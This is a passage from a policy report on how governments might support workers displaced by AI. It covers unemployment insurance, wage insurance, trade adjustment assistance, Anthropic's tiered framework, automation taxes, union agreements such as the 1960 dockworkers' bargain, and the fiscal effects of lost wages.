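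Job loss can also shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched Pennsylvania pay records with death records. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after a layoff was 50% to 100% higher than expected. If three in 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, that is 1.5 to three extra deaths per 1,000. The effect shrank quickly, but the death rate was still 10% to 15% higher after 20 years. If it stayed that high, a man laid off at 40 would lose 12 to 18 months of life. Men who lost more pay had larger increases in mortality, so replacing income might prevent some of these deaths, though the correlation does not prove it.

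### The China shock

When a large employer closes, the damage spreads to people who never worked there. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose factories made goods that China had begun to export with those whose factories made other goods. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries to predict its exports to the United States.

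Chinese competition accounted for about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In places exposed to it, unemployment rose, some people stopped looking for work, and wages fell even outside manufacturing. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual household earnings fell by about $549 per working-age adult, and government transfers rose by about $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme meant for people who lost their jobs to imports, provided 23 cents of the $58.

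Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2021 follow-up, *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that employment and income in the places exposed to Chinese imports were still depressed in 2019, nearly a decade after the surge in imports had levelled off. Economists had expected wages to recover as people moved away or changed industries. AI may do less damage to any single town, because offices are more widely spread than furniture or textile factories were, but workers would also have fewer unaffected places to move to.

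### What a worker in Florida would receive

Florida pays unemployed workers at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. That is $3,300 in total. State law allows up to 23 weeks when Florida's unemployment rate is high. The table compares these benefits, excluding any federal extension, with Davis and von Wachter's estimates for a worker who earned $60,000 a year.

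| | Layoff in a good job market | Layoff in a bad job market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated loss over 20 years | $84,000 | $168,000 |
| Florida's maximum benefit | $3,300 | $6,325 |
| Share of the loss replaced | 4% | 4% |

Florida is one of the least generous states. A state that paid half of her old wage for 26 weeks would give her $15,000, which is 18% of her loss in a good job market and 9% in a bad one. The comparison is a little unfair, because unemployment insurance exists to support people while they look for work, not to make up for lower pay afterwards. But no other American programme makes up for lower pay for most workers either.

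Florida's benefit of about $1,190 a month would also fall short of her $1,500 monthly mortgage payment while she searched. A federal law known as COBRA would let her keep her former employer's health plan, but she would have to pay the employer's share as well as her own. The full $700 a month would take nearly 60% of her benefit. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term support for unemployed Americans, ahead of any problem with the job market or the government's ability to run a programme.

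### Who gets unemployment insurance

Casselman (2026) reports in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* that most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but that labour experts doubt the system would cover many of the workers most at risk from AI. Workers generally qualify only if they earned enough over the previous year or so and are actively looking for a job, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* by Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank. In a separate analysis, Equitable Growth finds that the system leaves out contractors, the self-employed, many part-timers, people returning to work and most people in their first jobs.

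The excluded groups include the people with the clearest losses so far. A graduate whom no insurer hires has no earnings record, and a freelance translator has no employer paying into the system for her. The economist Liya Palagashvili suggests in The New York Times that states could create similar benefits for contractors, along with health and pension plans that workers keep when they change employers. Some people who already qualify for benefits never apply.

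When unemployment is high, a federal programme called Extended Benefits extends unemployment benefits by up to 13 weeks in most cases. Its basic test uses the insured unemployment rate, which counts only people who are drawing benefits. That rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. If AI pushed a state's rate from 3% to 6% and it stayed there, the rate would be well above its earlier average for the first two years. In the third year it would be no higher than before, so the extra weeks would stop, even though jobs were just as hard to find. States can adopt looser tests, but not all do.

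Congress has also repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions, and during the pandemic many states took months to pay them because their computer systems were outdated. Anthropic proposes an automatic trigger that works the same way in every state. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, combines automatic triggers with a national minimum benefit, which would help workers in states such as Florida.

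Longer unemployment benefits did little to reduce job search during the Great Recession and the pandemic, according to research that Anthropic cites, and they helped families keep up essential spending. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, used bank records to show that families cut their spending by about 12% when benefits ran out. They calculated that extending benefits does four times as much to steady a family's spending as raising them. Critics worry that longer benefits discourage people from working. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that such programmes have failed before and could idle millions of workers, but the evidence on extensions does not support so strong a claim. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, adds that discouraging work matters less if AI makes jobs permanently scarce, because many people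 would not find one however hard they looked.

### Retraining

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes for the unemployed, including training, from around the world. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year, partly because people in class are not looking for work. Results were better two or three years later, especially for training. Laid-off workers who retrain therefore need an income during the course, and the jobs they train for must still exist when they finish.

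Programmes that work closely with employers in one industry do better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2020) reviews randomised trials of programmes that train low-paid workers for jobs in fields such as health care and information technology. Participants earned over 10% more afterwards, mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations. But the programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the results may not apply to everyone who loses a job. A low-paid worker also has more to gain than a 50-year-old claims manager, who may be unable to match her old salary in any field she can enter within a year.

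AI makes it harder for retraining programmes to choose what to teach. A writer in The Sling, a publication on economics and competition policy, doubts that retraining will work, because AI threatens so many kinds of job that nobody knows which skills will last. Courses for junior programmers looked like a safe choice a few years ago. Short courses tied to current vacancies reduce the risk of training people for jobs that disappear, since a programme can stop teaching a skill as soon as employers stop hiring for it.

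### Sixty years of trade assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the longest American attempt to compensate people harmed by a change that was supposed to benefit the country as a whole. It resembles the test Kaldor proposed in 1939, except that the losers would get some money. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from 1962 people who lost their jobs to imports could receive up to 75% of their old wage for a year, including unemployment insurance, and for another 26 weeks if they were in training.

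Workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their layoff. Officials rejected all 26 applications filed in the programme's first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the payments and judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Far fewer people applied after that, perhaps because many thought the programme had ended. Unions called it "burial insurance". Congress let it lapse in 2022.

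For decades, evaluations suggested that the help did little good. A 2012 evaluation by Mathematica, a research company, compared recipients with other unemployed workers. After four years the recipients had nearly caught up with them in employment and earnings, but had not made up for their earlier losses. The comparison is difficult because people who enter a long training programme may have had worse prospects to begin with.

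Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared similar groups of workers whose applications went to stricter or more lenient officials, so that one group was approved more often. Hyman estimated that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, even though they gave up around $10,000 of income while they trained. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. This is the most convincing study of the programme, and it suggests that the help was worth having for those who got it. The programme's main failure was that it reached only a small minority of workers.

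### Insurance against lower pay

Most of the long-term loss comes after people return to work, and wage insurance is the only one of these programmes that pays for it directly. When a laid-off worker takes a worse-paid job, it covers part of the difference between the old and new wages. The American version, which was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, covered half of the difference for up to two years for workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid $50,000 a year or less (Marketplace, *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption*, 2024). The total could not exceed $10,000.

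If the claims handler is over 50 and takes a job at $42,000, she earns $18,000 a year less than before. Wage insurance pays her $9,000 in the first year and $1,000 in the second, when she reaches the $10,000 limit. She still bears $26,000 of the two-year loss and all of the loss after that.

The payments also give people a reason to accept a job sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above the age limit with people just below it, who had similar prospects but could not get the payments. Eligible workers returned to work faster and earned more in total over the following years. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* puts the increase in their chance of having a job at 8% to 17%.

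Hyman and colleagues also found that the programme paid for itself. Suppose the $10,000 leads the handler to start her new job three months earlier, in a state where unemployment insurance pays half her old wage. The government saves about $7,500 in benefits and collects perhaps $2,600 more in taxes, which together are slightly more than it paid her. The government loses money on anyone who would have taken the same job just as soon without the payments.

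Similar schemes abroad were less successful. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s offered randomly chosen workers 75% of the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Bloom and colleagues (2001) found that it raised full-time employment only slightly and saved almost nothing on unemployment benefits. Germany introduced a similar payment for workers over 50 in 2003, but few people claimed it, and Brussig and colleagues (2006) found no clear effect on employment. (AI Frontiers also groups Germany's better-known Kurzarbeit with wage insurance, but that scheme pays companies to cut hours rather than jobs.) The American result is strong evidence about older workers in industries hurt by trade, but weaker evidence that a national scheme would pay for itself.

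The American rules would also work poorly for people who lose their jobs to AI. Workers in the most exposed jobs earn more than average, and a programmer whose pay falls from $150,000 to $90,000 would get nothing because of the $50,000 limit. The minimum age would exclude younger workers. Relaxing these limits would make the programme more expensive, and employers might offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up half the difference.

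### Should aid go only to people displaced by AI?

Some proposals would reserve help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Third Way would tie wage insurance to AI displacement. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes a separate insurance scheme combining income support with retraining. The New York Times reports that Senator Ron Wyden is working on a bill to supplement the unemployment benefits of people who lose their jobs to AI and retrain. Targeted aid costs less than help for everyone, so each recipient can get more, and legislators can more easily justify charging AI companies for it.

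But somebody has to decide which layoffs AI caused. Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 claims handlers in a year in which it buys an AI service, loses a big customer and moves some work to the Philippines. The managers may not know how many of the 100 layoffs each change caused. Customs officials at least keep records of imports, yet workers in the 1960s still could not prove that imports had caused their layoffs. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes how Meta laid off 8,000 people in May and said it was turning towards AI. Observers read such announcements either as a sign of what is coming or as "AI washing", an excuse for having hired too many people.

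Employers would also change the reasons they give for layoffs if money depended on them, blaming the economy to avoid higher taxes on AI layoffs, or blaming AI to get their staff better benefits at public expense. A test of whether AI caused a layoff would not help a waiter who loses his job because the office across the street has closed, or a graduate whose job was never created.

Choosing occupations in advance would be simpler, but it relies on predictions that can be badly wrong. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better, yet demand for radiologists has grown since. The article proposes fixing unemployment insurance for everyone instead, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*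 similarly calls for better support for people who lose a job "for any reason".

The case is stronger for giving basic support regardless of why a worker lost her job, because her mortgage payment is due whatever the cause. Extra help for particular groups can still make sense if it doesn't require individual proof. For example, a government could offer longer benefits and paid training to everyone laid off from an occupation in which employment had fallen by a fifth in two years, whatever the reason. Some recipients would have lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, but they too would have been laid off from a shrinking occupation. According to Windfall Trust, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) recommends a limited, modernised form of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Such a programme would work best with a rule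 of this kind.

### Transition insurance and other new plans

In October 2026, the economist Robert Litan published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which presents transition insurance as a new way to protect workers from disruption by AI and estimates what it would cost. He had proposed a national wage insurance scheme with Lori Kletzer in 2001.

The cost of any such insurance depends on how many people claim at the same time, so a scheme that is cheap in a slow transition can be impossible to fund from wages in a fast one. Suppose a scheme pays $20,000 to each laid-off worker, and the workers who still have jobs share the bill. If one worker in 100 claims each year, the others pay about $200 each. If ten claim, the other 90 pay about $2,200 each. If half of all workers claim, the rest pay $20,000 each, which is a third of a $60,000 salary.

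Charging employers for their own layoffs would change who pays for benefits and might discourage some layoffs. American unemployment insurance already partly does this by taxing companies at a higher rate if they lay off more people. But the tax has a ceiling, so a company that dismisses a large part of its staff may not pay the full cost of their benefits, according to AI Frontiers. A company that replaces contractors or stops hiring pays nothing extra.

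In November, Equitable Growth published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which starts from the view that uncertainty about the pace and size of AI job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Equitable Growth had concluded in its earlier study of trade assistance that aid should match the scale of the losses, arrive quickly and let workers choose their own path. It also wanted to reduce layoffs, for instance by favouring investment in AI that makes workers more productive and by strengthening workers' bargaining power.

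These principles are a useful test for transition insurance. A new scheme could pay more than unemployment insurance and cover people it leaves out, but Congress would have to create the scheme and an agency would have to learn to run it. Raising and extending existing benefits would be faster. If the new scheme required proof that AI had caused the layoff, it would probably repeat the delays of the 1960s.

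### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework links the government's response to the unemployment rate. It covers the AI that Anthropic expected to be available within about a year, and the responses it describes are less specific at higher unemployment rates.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
| --- | --- |
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training linked to employers, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that retain staff |
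| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, extra help for the industries hit hardest, monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support for a large part of the workforce, new taxes, ways to share the profits of AI, more public money for jobs such as care and teaching |

The payments for people who cannot find a first job would close the largest gap in unemployment insurance. But they begin only in the second tier, and the young people they are meant for are already being harmed with unemployment at 4.0%. It is also unclear when the third tier would start. If a government waited for unemployment to pass its 1933 level of about 25%, it would act far too late.

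Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the public deals with job losses. It sells the technology that could cause them, and most of its framework concerns what the government should do and pay for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic commits $350 million of its own money, with $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. It also says it is willing to pay its fair share of tax, but gives no amount. Windfall Trust suggests that Anthropic could show it means this by giving the public some of its shares when it lists on the stock market, and notes that the company has not promised to do so. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its proposals wrong, and economists with nothing to gain from AI sales have long supported automatic benefit extensions.

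A more practical objection is that the unemployment rate rises late and misses people who give up looking for work. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, unemployment rises by two percentage points while the share of adults in the labour force falls by four percentage points. If 62 of every 100 adults are in the labour force and 4% of those are unemployed, about 59.5 have jobs. In the severe scenario, 58 are in the labour force and 6% of those are unemployed, so about 54.5 have jobs. One job in 12 has gone, but at 6% unemployment the country is still close to Anthropic's first tier. If the four people who left the labour force had kept looking for work, the rate would be 12%, well into the second tier.

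Anthropic recognises part of the problem and wants governments to watch labour-force participation, wages and labour's share of income too, but it keeps unemployment as the main trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is almost as familiar, and it also reflects job losses among people who stop looking for work. A separate measure of hiring among people in their early twenties could trigger help for new graduates.

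### When there are no jobs to return to

Almost all of these programmes assume that a laid-off worker can find another job. Suppose 100 people compete for 60 vacancies that any of them could fill after a short course. If the government trains 30 of them, those 30 will probably all find work, and a study comparing them with the other 70 would show a large benefit from training. But 40 people would still be unemployed, because there are only 60 jobs.

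Crépon and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with young, educated jobseekers in 235 local labour markets in France, varying the share who were offered job-search help from market to market. Those who got help were more likely to find a stable job within eight months. But some of their gains came at the expense of jobseekers who did not get help, especially where jobs were scarce, and the overall benefit was very small. The best American results for wage insurance and trade assistance come from comparisons between workers, so they could overstate the overall benefit for the same reason.

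Retraining office workers for jobs in hospitals or on building sites would help much less if AGI could also operate robots. Wage insurance pays nothing to people who don't find a new job, and unemployment insurance runs out. Anthropic concedes that, if AI replaces most human labour, there may be no realistic combination of retraining and job matching that would restore full employment.

The government could create jobs itself. Edwards suggests letting people choose public work over unemployment benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme, and temporary Census jobs. The writer in The Sling also prefers a federal jobs programme to retraining, partly because new graduates would gain experience. Public jobs avoid the problem of the 60 vacancies because they create new ones. They cost more than benefits, though, because the government must pay for supervisors,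 offices and equipment as well as wages. Once AI could do the same work better and more cheaply, these jobs would mostly be a way to give people an income on condition that they came to work.

If jobs stayed scarce for good, insurance would make less sense, because it protects people against a loss that most of them will never suffer. Marinescu would therefore keep two systems ready, one to insure workers during a temporary shock and one to guarantee an income if the shortage of jobs lasts. Anthropic would move gradually from the first to the second by bringing people's benefits closer to a common level the longer they were out of work. A former lawyer might at first receive much more than a former receptionist, but that difference would be hard to justify after several years in which there were no jobs for either.

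## Should the replacement of workers be slowed?

Economic models support slowing automation for a while if displaced workers can eventually move to other jobs but need time and money to do it. The optimal taxes in these models are modest, roughly 5–10% of the cost of the technology, and fade over two or three decades. The case for slowing automation is weaker if AGI leaves few jobs to move to, because a delay then only postpones the loss. Rules that make layoffs harder can also hurt young applicants, who already have the clearest losses from AI.

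### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) studies workers whose income falls when a machine takes over their occupation and partly recovers once they find a new one. Borrowing against their future pay would let them keep up their spending in the meantime, but banks rarely lend to people without a job.

Suppose a company can borrow at 5%, so $100 today is worth as much to it as $105 next year. The claims handler in the earlier example, who is behind on her mortgage, might give up $130 next year to have $100 today. Automating early takes income from her when she needs it most, and the company has no reason to consider this. Companies therefore automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that does not care about inequality.

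In a version of Beraja and Zorzi's model matched to American wages since 1980, the best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5–7% over ten years and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to reach its halfway point instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. The overall gain is only 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi had put it at 4% in a 2022 draft, so the result evidently depends heavily on how they set up the model.

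A government would not need the tax if it gave displaced workers enough money immediately. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the tax's benefits with payments would take about $19,000 per worker whose job is automated, or $1.1 trillion in total, while Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. This comparison understates the relative cost of delay, because payments mostly transfer money between people, while delaying automation also reduces output.

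The argument also depends on pay recovering. If the losses are permanent, workers have no higher future income to borrow against, so this reason for delay largely disappears.

### The cost of abrupt change

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, argue for slowing automation as a matter of fairness, because a dollar matters more to people whose income has dropped. They estimate that only 2.7% of American workers in routine jobs moved to other work each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in the same kind of job after ten years. In their model, automation cuts these workers' income by 12% between 1985 and 2000, and their income recovers by 2025. The best response in the model would have been to tax the technology at 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, then gradually lower the tax.

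The model supports a temporary tax on the use of AI, but it does not support slowing AI research to save jobs. A small tax mainly discourages companies from using machines that are barely cheaper than people, so the country loses little output. Slower invention, by contrast, makes the machines more expensive in every use.

The case for delay would fail if workers could change jobs quickly. Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply in 1990. They find that cutting them that fast would have been justified only if workers had changed jobs at a rate of 20% a year, and the actual rate was about 3%. Aid that reached only the people harmed by a technology would also be better than a tax, because it would not discourage anyone from using the technology. But the history of trade assistance shows that it is hard to establish who those people are.

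Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, adds the problem of crowded retraining programmes. In his model, the number of people who retrain and find work each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people looking for a new job or retraining, Z is the most that the system can handle in a year and ρ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no crowding. He sets ρ at 1.26 a year, which means an average of nine or ten months. If a town can handle at most 100 people a year, a steady group of 50 takes about 13 months each, while a group of 400 takes about four years. Some of them give up.

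In this model, AI eventually automates 35% of work, however quickly it is adopted. If adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6 to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%. Even in the slower case, each worker displaced at the busiest time costs the others in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average pay.

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that faster adoption is worth the damage if AI raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by 12% if free time has no value. He compares these thresholds with estimates of 4.1% and 9.4%, based on OECD research, so the answer depends on which figures are used. AGI might raise productivity by much more, which would favour faster adoption, although his calculation gives no extra weight to the people who lose. Doubling the capacity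 to retrain workers lowers the 7.2% threshold to 3.4%, which makes extra training places a partial alternative to delay.

All three models assume that displaced workers can find other work. If AGI could also operate robots, many could not, and a delay would mainly give them a few more years of wages and give the government more time to arrange permanent support.

### Which taxes would slow automation

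A tax on profits would not slow the replacement of workers. In the earlier example of two competing firms, a firm gained $1,000 a month by replacing a worker and cost its rival $2,000. If the government takes half of all profits, the firm still gains $500, so it still replaces the worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the same is true of any proportional profits tax. A levy of more than $1,000 a month on each automated job would change the firm's decision.

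Governments could also stop favouring automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the American tax system taxes labour more heavily than capital and has encouraged more automation than is good for society. They estimate that the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would have raised employment by about 4% in the 2010s. Beraja and Zorzi likewise say their result may justify smaller subsidies for automation, and not necessarily a new tax.

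*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start considering switching to manual ones, which could happen soon.

### Steering invention towards workers

A government could also try to influence what companies invent. A navigation system lets someone drive for a living in a city they do not know, while a driverless car replaces the driver. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that favouring inventions that help workers over those that replace them does the most good where the safety net is bad at sharing income.

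Suppose an extra dollar is worth $1.50 to a typical worker and 50 cents to a typical owner, who is richer. An invention that costs workers $10 and earns owners $14 adds $4 to output, but by these values it does $8 of harm. Another invention, which earns workers $3 and owners nothing, adds only $3 to output but does $4.50 of good. Under the tax formula in a 2021 draft by Korinek and Stiglitz, the government would tax the first invention by $12 and subsidise the second by $1.50.

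If owners could transfer $12 to workers without losses, the first invention would leave both groups $2 better off and nobody would need to discourage it. But if 40% of the money were lost to tax avoidance and administration, even transferring the full $14 would not make up for the workers' loss.

The draft also finds that companies prefer inventions that make workers with bargaining power easier to replace, even if those inventions make production less efficient. Some steering would therefore correct a bias in what companies choose to develop.

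As technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, because workers are poorer and need the help more. Beyond a certain point it becomes less useful, and Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that governments should rely more on redistribution. An invention that raises wages by a tenth gives workers another 6% of national income if wages make up 60% of that income, but only 0.5% if they make up 5%. Past that point, steering should aim more at people's well-being than at their productivity. The model does not predict when an economy will get there.

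Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts the distinction between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, but considers it nearly impossible to base a policy on it. The letter-drafting software in the earlier example does both. This overlap is a serious problem for a tax that requires officials to classify each product, but less of a problem for broader measures, such as lower taxes on wages or public research into tools for nurses and teachers.

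### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

Workers can negotiate the terms of automation if employers still need their labour. On the US West Coast, dockworkers had long protected their jobs with rules on the size of loads, the number of men in a gang and how often they handled the same cargo. In October 1960 their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, gave up many of these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men, as long as they did not overwork the rest.

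In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed pay for at least 35 hours a week if machines, rather than a fall in trade, reduced the available work. It also paid for early retirement. A man who left at 62 received $7,920, or $220 a month until he was 65. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

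The guarantee covered only fully registered men, not the partly registered "B men" and casual workers, who would be the first to lose work. The union's workforce could shrink as members retired, so some of the harm fell on young men who would otherwise have become dockworkers.

The ports were busy in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the fund had $13 million left in 1966. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union paid $1,200 to each of its 10,000 full-time longshoremen, and the next contract dropped the 35-hour guarantee. Shipping containers then sharply reduced the work. In 1971 the dockworkers began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to eligible B men, but capped employers'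 required contributions at $5.2 million a year.

The 1960 agreement worked well for the men it covered while trade was growing. But the guarantee ended before the technology had its full effect, and an AI agreement that lasts only a few years could easily end too early as well.

### Recent agreements on automation and AI

Later contracts differ in whether they limit the technology or only set conditions for its use.

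| Agreement | What employers may do | What workers receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West Coast dockworkers, 2008 | Automate terminals | Better benefits, with a pay guarantee and training in the current contract |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2025 | Add some new technology after agreeing on staffing, but not fully automate terminals | A pay rise of about 62% over six years |
| Hollywood screenwriters, 2023 | Use AI, but not credit it as a writer or force writers to use it | Notice when a studio gives them AI-generated material |
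| Hollywood actors, 2023 | Make digital copies of actors who consent | Pay for the copies, and notice and bargaining over synthetic performers |

The dockworkers' agreements directly protect workers' jobs or pay. The screenwriters' agreement protects credit and fees, but studios can still commission fewer scripts.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study in which union members' paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at non-automated ones between 2015 and 2021. The association represents employers, and the automated terminals may have taken business from the others, so the finding is weak evidence that automation creates dock work overall.

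Dockworkers can bargain well because ships have few other places to unload. Most claims handlers have no union, and their employers can send the work elsewhere. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so union agreements would leave out most of the people at risk.

### Paying employers to keep people

Anthropic proposes tax credits over several years for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. Suppose the claims handler, who costs $6,200 a month, could do $5,500 worth of other work. A credit of $1,000 a month would make it profitable to keep her. If the insurer had no useful work for her, the credit would be far too small.

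Credits can also go to companies that would have kept their staff anyway. If an insurer would have kept 90 of its 100 claims handlers and the credit saves another five, the government pays for 95 people, which works out to $19,000 a month for each job saved. Requiring companies to give workers a new role reduces this waste but also gives them a reason to invent job titles. Anthropic acknowledges the risks of fraud and of keeping unproductive companies alive.

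Short-time work spreads a shortage of work across a company's staff. Under Germany's Kurzarbeit, a worker without children whose hours fall by half gets half her pay from her employer and 60% of the lost net pay from the state, which leaves her with about 80% of her usual net pay. This works well in a recession because the company keeps experienced staff until orders return. If AI has permanently taken over the work, the state must either keep paying indefinitely or eventually let the layoffs happen.

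A shorter working week could share the work without a permanent subsidy. If the amount of work falls by a fifth, 100 people can work 32 hours each instead of 80 people working 40. But if the 100 workers keep their full weekly pay, each hour costs the employer 25% more, and AI becomes more attractive. France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, and most workers kept their monthly pay. Those who had worked 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs, according to the economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz. If hourly pay stays the same instead, all 100 workers lose a fifth of their weekly pay.

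### Notice and dismissal rules

American employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but in 2003 the Government Accountability Office found that employers had given notice in only about a third of the cases that seemed to require it. Since March 2025, New York has also asked employers on its notice form whether automation contributed to the layoffs. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would require large companies to report AI-related job cuts to the federal government. Such reports could help governments see a problem early, but companies can attribute the cuts to other causes, and a notice period gives workers only a short time to prepare.

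Dismissal law can slow the replacement of workers. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published an arbitration ruling in favour of a man who had collected map data until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. Chinese law allows employers to end a contract if a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to carry out. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own choice and did not count as such a change. They said the company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or find him another post.

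Most American workers have no comparable protection, because employers can usually dismiss them for any reason that isn't illegal. Stronger rules would help people who already have jobs, but a company that expects dismissing staff to be difficult may hire fewer people or use AI from the start instead.

### What delay would cost

Slowing the replacement of workers would make customers wait longer for cheaper services and patients wait longer for better care. If an AI system could save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by two years would mean 2,000 preventable deaths. A levy on replaced jobs would not affect AI that finds new drugs by doing work nobody does now. But the levy could make an AI doctor more expensive for people who cannot afford a human one, so there is a good case for exempting medical uses.

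Work could also move abroad. Advisor Perspectives warns that the United States would fall behind its competitors if it held AI back and they did not. An insurer could buy claims handling from a foreign company that uses untaxed AI, although a hospital could not move its wards abroad. Taxing imported services in the same way would reduce this problem, but tax officials would struggle to find out whether a foreign supplier used AI or workers.

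Anthropic similarly argues that a company that held back alone would lose customers to its rivals. It would support rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement if they applied to the whole field and disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. It associates that point with about 10% unemployment. Waiting until then avoids giving up the benefits of AI to prevent a problem that may never become that serious. But Beraja and Zorzi's tax begins when automation does, and by the time unemployment reached 10%, much of the damage that a slower pace could prevent would already have happened. Hiring or employment figures could trigger the rules sooner, as they could for benefits.

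Young applicants need particular attention because they lose experience as well as pay. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior tasks teach workers what they need for more demanding jobs later. A tax on layoffs would do nothing for these applicants and would encourage companies to shrink by not replacing people who leave. A levy on automated work would cost an insurer the same whether it dismissed a claims handler or never hired a trainee.

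## What could governments tax if wages shrink?

Governments could replace much of the revenue they now get from wages by taxing what people buy and profits above the return investors need. Taxing AI itself is harder, because taxing businesses' use of it makes production less efficient, and taxing only consumers' use misses the companies that replace workers with it. Faster growth would help public budgets, but most of the improvement would disappear if public spending grew as fast as the economy.

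### What one lost salary costs the government

In the earlier example, the claims handler and her employer paid $1,400 a month in income and payroll taxes. When the insurer replaces her with an AI service, it saves $5,000 a month, and the government's loss depends on what happens to that money. Dynan and colleagues put the combined federal tax on unusually high profits at about 28%, because companies pay 21% and shareholders later pay roughly 9% of what is left. If the insurer kept all $5,000 as unusually high profit, the government would get its $1,400 back. If competition forced the insurer to cut its premiums by that amount, the government would get nothing from the insurer, though customers would have more to spend on other things.

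Even in the better case, Congress would have to decide to spend the new revenue on the pensions and medical care that payroll taxes now fund. The government would also have new costs, such as unemployment benefits and perhaps public health insurance for the handler's family.

### Faster growth and the federal debt

Dynan and colleagues start from a Congressional Budget Office forecast in which federal debt rises from 101% of annual output in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They then add AI to the forecast in four ways, keeping policy unchanged.

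| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056, as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official forecast | None | – | 175% |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | All households, in proportion to income | 136% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | About 126% |
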